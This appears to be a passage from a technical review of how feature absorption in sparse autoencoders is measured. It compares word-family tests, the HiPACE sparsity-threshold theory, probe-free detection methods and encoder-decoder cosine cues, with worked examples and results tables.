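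Removing the whole probe direction from the activation at the word's position, and checking whether the model's answer changes, would help to separate the readings. If the answer doesn't change, the model isn't using that direction at that point, and zero absorptions by ablation is not evidence about how the SAE represents capitalisation. If it does change, one could then ablate the active latents that carry the direction, first one at a time and then together. A large joint effect with small individual effects would mean that the ablation test had missed shared absorption.

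The audit's title refers to the standard absorption metric, but its dominance test differs from the main score in *SAEBench*, which includes shared absorption and so doesn't require one latent to dominate. The test is closer to the full-absorption rate, though the rules still differ. A latent that supplies 45% of the projection meets the 40% minimum for full absorption but fails a dominance ratio of 3 if another latent supplies 40%. If the top latent supplies only 9% and the next supplies 2%, the top latent passes the ratio but fails the minimum. The audit therefore doesn't show how inaccurate SAEBench's own scores would be for capitalisation. If the concept is spread over many latents, the unfiltered average could be well above 0.12.

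The evidence is also thin in other ways, most of which Dvořák lists. Capitalisation is the only property with enough candidate tokens. Words in all capitals and common suffixes had 9 to 33, and finding no absorption among 9 tokens is compatible with a true rate of 28%. All the SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, and all the results come from one person's blog, although the code and a longer technical report are public. The audit is a good reason to run both tests on any new concept, but it is too limited to measure how wrong either test is.

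### Weekdays, colours and other families

In their paper on subspace-aware SAEs, Dalili and Mahdavi run a broader test that uses meanings instead of spelling. They chose ten families of words, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They collected occurrences of the members in ordinary web text and other documents, and added unrelated tokens as negatives. They then trained a probe for family membership on half of the examples and tested it on the other half.

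Word lists make reasonable labels, but they are less exact than first letters because "May" can be a verb and "orange" a fruit. In a separate steering experiment, the researchers kept "May" and "March" only where they occurred in dates. Ordinary text also includes context that the spelling template leaves out, so a weekday probe may partly respond to discussion of schedules.

The absorption thresholds were the same as for letters. The table gives the average projection-based score and then the full-absorption rate for GPT-2 small, in percent, with 24,576 decoder columns.

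| Design | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 49.2 / 27.1 | 52.7 / 25.0 | 54.3 / 20.6 |
| BatchTopK | 48.8 / 30.0 | 55.2 / 29.6 | 65.9 / 27.2 |
| Matryoshka | 32.0 / 18.0 | 46.4 / 25.2 | 59.4 / 22.3 |
| Subspace-aware | 5.5 / 0.8 | 23.9 / 10.9 | 45.7 / 0.8 |

The three ordinary designs have much higher average scores on word families than on letters. For BatchTopK at an L0 of 60, the average is five times as high. The Matryoshka SAE had the highest average score of all four designs on letters at every L0, but on word families it has the lowest of the three ordinary designs at L0s of 60 and 120.

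Noise accounts for some of this but probably not all. With three seeds, the Matryoshka SAE's lead over TopK at an L0 of 60 is about 2.6 standard errors. At an L0 of 120, the TopK scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, so the lead over TopK isn't meaningful, but the lead over BatchTopK is clear. The lead disappears at half the width, where the three designs are within five points of each other at both L0 values. It is safe to conclude that first letters can't stand in for other concepts when ranking these SAEs, but not that Matryoshka SAEs are reliably better at semantic families.

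Average scores on GPT-2, however, rise with L0 for word families, as they mostly did for letters. This weakens the explanation in *SAEBench* that small models differ from Gemma because they represent the test concepts less robustly, since GPT-2 presumably represents weekdays and colours fairly well. The full-absorption rates for the ordinary designs don't rise consistently, so the increase in the averages probably comes from partial or shared contributions.

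### What counts as a unit, and what counts as splitting

The subspace-aware SAE has a big advantage in the table, but word families were scored differently from letters. Each coordinate of a group counted as a separate latent for letters, while a whole group of six coordinates counted as one unit for word families. A shift of the weekday direction from one coordinate to another within a group therefore did not affect the score.

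There is a good argument for scoring this way, because the group is what a person would inspect, and the choice of coordinates inside it is arbitrary. But group size matters a lot. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six columns to two at an L0 of 120, the average score rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%. On letters, the same change raised it only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

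Large groups could score well by detecting a family of concepts without distinguishing its members. The researchers tested for this by predicting which member was present, such as Tuesday, from the coordinates of the unit chosen for the family. One group of six columns gave 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for up to six latents from a BatchTopK SAE, the best of the ordinary designs. The groups therefore seem to represent both the general concept and the specific one.

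Small families cause another problem for all the designs. The splitting test's F1 threshold of 0.03 suits first letters, where a latent for one word covers few of the examples. Suppose a family has 16 equally common members, and the general latent fires on 15 of them without errors. Its F1 is 0.968. Adding the latent for the missing member raises F1 to 1, a gain of 0.032, so the test accepts it as a main latent and the score shows no absorption. In a smaller family the gain is larger, so a latent that absorbs a whole member will usually look like splitting, even though this is the same kind of absorption that happened to "short".

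As with letters, a high score can also come from an SAE that never had a general latent. For example, an SAE might have one latent for each of 16 countries and none for countries in general. If the search for main latents stops at ten, as it did for letters, the latents for the other six countries will look like absorbing latents, and the full-absorption rate could be as high as 6/16, or 37.5%. This may explain some of the high rates in the table. Reporting how many main latents each family needed, and whether any one of them covers most of the family's members, would show how often this happens.

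### A different event with the same name

Zhang's *HiPACE*, another study of word families, uses "absorption" for a different problem, in which an SAE stops representing apples, bananas and pears separately and represents them all by a shared fruit direction. In the "starts with S" example, the general latent fails to fire when a specific one does, whereas in *HiPACE*'s case the specific latents have disappeared and only the general one remains. That general latent could have perfect recall for fruit and an absorption rate of zero.

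The theory behind *HiPACE* starts from an activation that contains k members of a family at once. Each member has the direction v + αr, where v is the shared direction, r is the member's own direction at right angles to it, and α sets how distinctive the members are. If three fruits are present, the activation is

3v + α(r₁ + r₂ + r₃).

Suppose each active latent costs λ. An SAE with one latent per fruit reconstructs this perfectly and pays 3λ. An SAE with only a fruit latent pays λ for the latent and 3α² for the missing detail. The shared latent is cheaper when 3α² + λ is less than 3λ, or when λ is above 1.5α². For k members, the threshold is

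λ = α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² for two members and falls towards α² as the number of members, k, grows. For a single member there is no threshold, because the fruit latent incurs the same penalty as the apple latent and reconstructs less. This limits what the theory can explain about spelling, where each token is one word. Only one child of "starts with S" is present at a time, so the theory gives no reason to expect the children to collapse.

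Zhang compared the loss under the two strategies on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and distinctiveness. The point where the shared latent began to give the lower loss was always within about 5% of the formula's prediction. This mostly confirms the arithmetic. Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test, and they switched strategy within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with the largest families, the SAEs kept the shared latent together with some specific ones.

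The study used the language model Pythia-160M and public TopK SAEs, and took families from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into categories and subcategories. It measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched a family's shared direction than they matched the directions of its individual members. A family with a high threshold should keep its specific latents, which would make this gap smaller, so the predicted correlation between threshold and gap is negative.

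The correlation was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11 for the 50 families on which the measure was developed. The researchers then fixed every choice and repeated the analysis on new families, finding correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families). To check that real categories mattered, they replaced each family's members with words from other families and recalculated the correlation 500 times. None of the shuffled correlations matched the real one at either layer, which gives a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 draws.

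Fixing the analysis before looking at new families makes these results much more credible than the first set alone, but they support a narrower claim than the formula makes. Nobody knows how many members of a family are active in a real activation, so Zhang used family size in place of k. For families of 4 to 10 members, k/(k − 1) only ranges from 1.33 to 1.11, and the correlations control for family size, so almost all the remaining variation in the formula's prediction comes from α². The results therefore mainly show that families with more distinctive members have decoder directions that favour the shared direction less, which one might expect for reasons other than a sparsity penalty.

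An earlier test, based on which latents fire, failed. The researchers had preregistered that the correlation should be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. They attribute this to a flaw in the measure, which gave small families higher scores by chance, and they developed the decoder measure afterwards. The failed test is more relevant to anyone who treats latents as detectors, because it concerned firing.

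Zhang distinguishes these meanings and notes that the formula doesn't predict that a latent will fail to fire on part of its concept. A claim that a design "reduces absorption" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other. For example, a Matryoshka SAE might keep its general latents firing, while the theory predicts that it drops specific ones at a lower penalty.

### Looking for absorption without a probe

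All of these tests start with a concept that someone has chosen and labelled. This is a serious restriction because an SAE has thousands of latents, and most have no list of correct examples. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ehrenborg tried to find absorption from the latents alone.

The idea depends on two properties that a general latent and its absorbing latent should share. They should never fire on the same token, because sparsity has made them mutually exclusive, and they should have similar effects on the rest of the model, because both write the general direction. A version of the two-feature example shows both properties. Let d₁ again be "starts with S" and d₂ be "short". The general latent has the encoder d₁ − d₂ and writes d₁. The absorbing latent has the encoder d₁ + d₂ with an offset of −1 and writes d₁ + d₂.

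| Word | Activation | General latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sam" | d₁ | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "short" | d₁ + d₂ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Ehrenborg uses a second SAE at a later layer to compare the latents' effects. Suppose this SAE has one latent that responds to d₁ and another that responds to d₂. Ablating the general latent on "Sam" lowers only the d₁ latent, while ablating the absorbing latent on "short" lowers both. The method therefore looks for pairs of latents that never fire together and share an effect, where one of the two also has an additional effect.

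This fails if the later SAE has absorbed the same feature in the same way. It then has one latent for S-words other than "short" and another for "short". Ablating the general latent affects only the first, and ablating the absorbing latent affects only the second, so the two ablated latents seem to have nothing in common. The method works only if the later SAE splits the feature differently, and there is no way to know in advance whether it does.

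### Why the search failed on Gemma 2 2B

Ehrenborg tried the method on Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The method listed the effects of each latent in the earlier SAE on every latent in the later one, then compared pairs of earlier latents by the cosine similarity of their lists. If the method worked, pairs with absorption would form a separate cluster at high similarity. No such cluster appeared, and some pairs at both ends of the similarity range looked like absorption.

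Some of the pairs it produced seemed unrelated. Others had not fired together in about a million prompts, but did once someone wrote a suitable sentence. Still others were pairs of latents for single tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama". These can never fire on the same token, and they have similar effects because they concern the same person, but neither has absorbed anything.

Rare latents make the first condition weak. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 would fire together about once in ten billion tokens, so a large sample would usually contain no such case. Many of the millions of possible pairs will therefore look mutually exclusive. Ehrenborg suggests asking a language model to write text in which both latents should fire. For a latent about words starting with E and another about pachyderms, the model could try "elephant". That would remove some false pairs,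 but not pairs such as the latents for "Barack" and "Obama".

The second condition may also hold only weakly in real absorption. In the two-feature example, the general latent's effects are (1, 0) and the absorbing latent's are (1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the specific direction is five times as strong as the general one, as in the earlier estimate for "short", the absorbing latent's effects are closer to (1, 5), and the similarity falls to 0.20 because most of its effect concerns the word itself. Related latents with no absorption between them could easily score higher.

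*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) analyses a measure that compares two latents' effects input by input, and proves that for small effects it can't exceed the similarity of the latents' activations. Two latents that never fire together therefore score zero, however similar the directions they write. A search for absorption has to summarise each latent's effects over its own tokens before comparing them, which discards information about context.

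### Comparing two SAEs

Suvorikova and colleagues also describe how to detect absorption by comparing two SAEs trained on the same activations. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation. They then use optimal transport to match the weight in one SAE to the weight in the other so that the matched latents' activations are as similar as possible overall.

Suppose one SAE has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", and in a second SAE the "short" latent has absorbed the general "starts with S" direction. As in the earlier example, the S feature occurs on 25% of inputs at strength 1, and "short" on 5%. The general latent in the first SAE has a weight of 0.25, of which 0.05 comes from "short". The matching assigns 80% of this weight to the second SAE's general latent and 20% to its absorbing latent. That 20% is the absorbed share, and measuring it requires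 no labeled words.

Splitting also divides a latent's weight among several others, but each new latent receives weight only from the old one, as when a latent for L splits into capital and lowercase versions. An absorbing latent receives weight from both the general latent and the specific one.

The proof covers only these four latents, while in full SAEs thousands compete for the same weight. The specific latent's activations must also be proportional to the general one's wherever both are present. The method needs one SAE that hasn't absorbed the feature, because two SAEs that have absorbed it in the same way will match perfectly. A narrow SAE and a wide one might make a useful pair, since the narrow one is less likely to have the specific latent, but hedging could then distort the general latent. Suvorikova and colleagues present the result as an interpretation of idealised absorption.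 In their experiments on four language models, they compare SAEs trained from different random starting points but don't test the method as a detector.

### The difference between encoder and decoder

A cheaper cue is the mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder, which needs only the weights of one SAE. For a single absorbed word it can be too small to notice, but the effect adds up when a latent loses many words. If a general latent has lost n children, all at right angles to each other and five times as strong as the general direction, its encoder subtracts a fifth of each, and the cosine is

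1/√(1 + n/25).

This gives 0.94 for three children and 0.49 for 79, the typical number of absorbing latents per letter in one of the SAEs discussed earlier. The real figure would be closer to 1, because children that share directions need fewer separate corrections and partial absorption needs smaller ones.

In the *HiPACE* study, the latents that most often fired strongest on each family had a median cosine of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.59. Zhang takes this as evidence that the latents are mostly clean. Under the formula, though, a latent with three fully absorbed children would also have a cosine of 0.94. The same value could equally come from an encoder that is tilted away from overlapping features so that the latent doesn't fire on them, which is sensible in superposition.

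Comparing pairs of latents is more specific. In the table above, the decoders of the general and absorbing latents have a cosine of 0.71 because both write d₁, while their encoders are orthogonal. In the version of the proof where the absorbing latent's encoder is just d₂, the encoders have a cosine of −0.71. In both cases, the decoders are more similar than the encoders. One could rank all pairs by the difference between decoder and encoder cosines, then check the highest-ranked pairs for tokens on which only one latent fires. For a latent like "short", the decoder cosine would be closer to 0.2 than to 0.71. That is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions, but related latents, such as those for two weekdays, might easily reach it too. A high rank would be a reason to collect labels for the concept the pair shares and train a probe.
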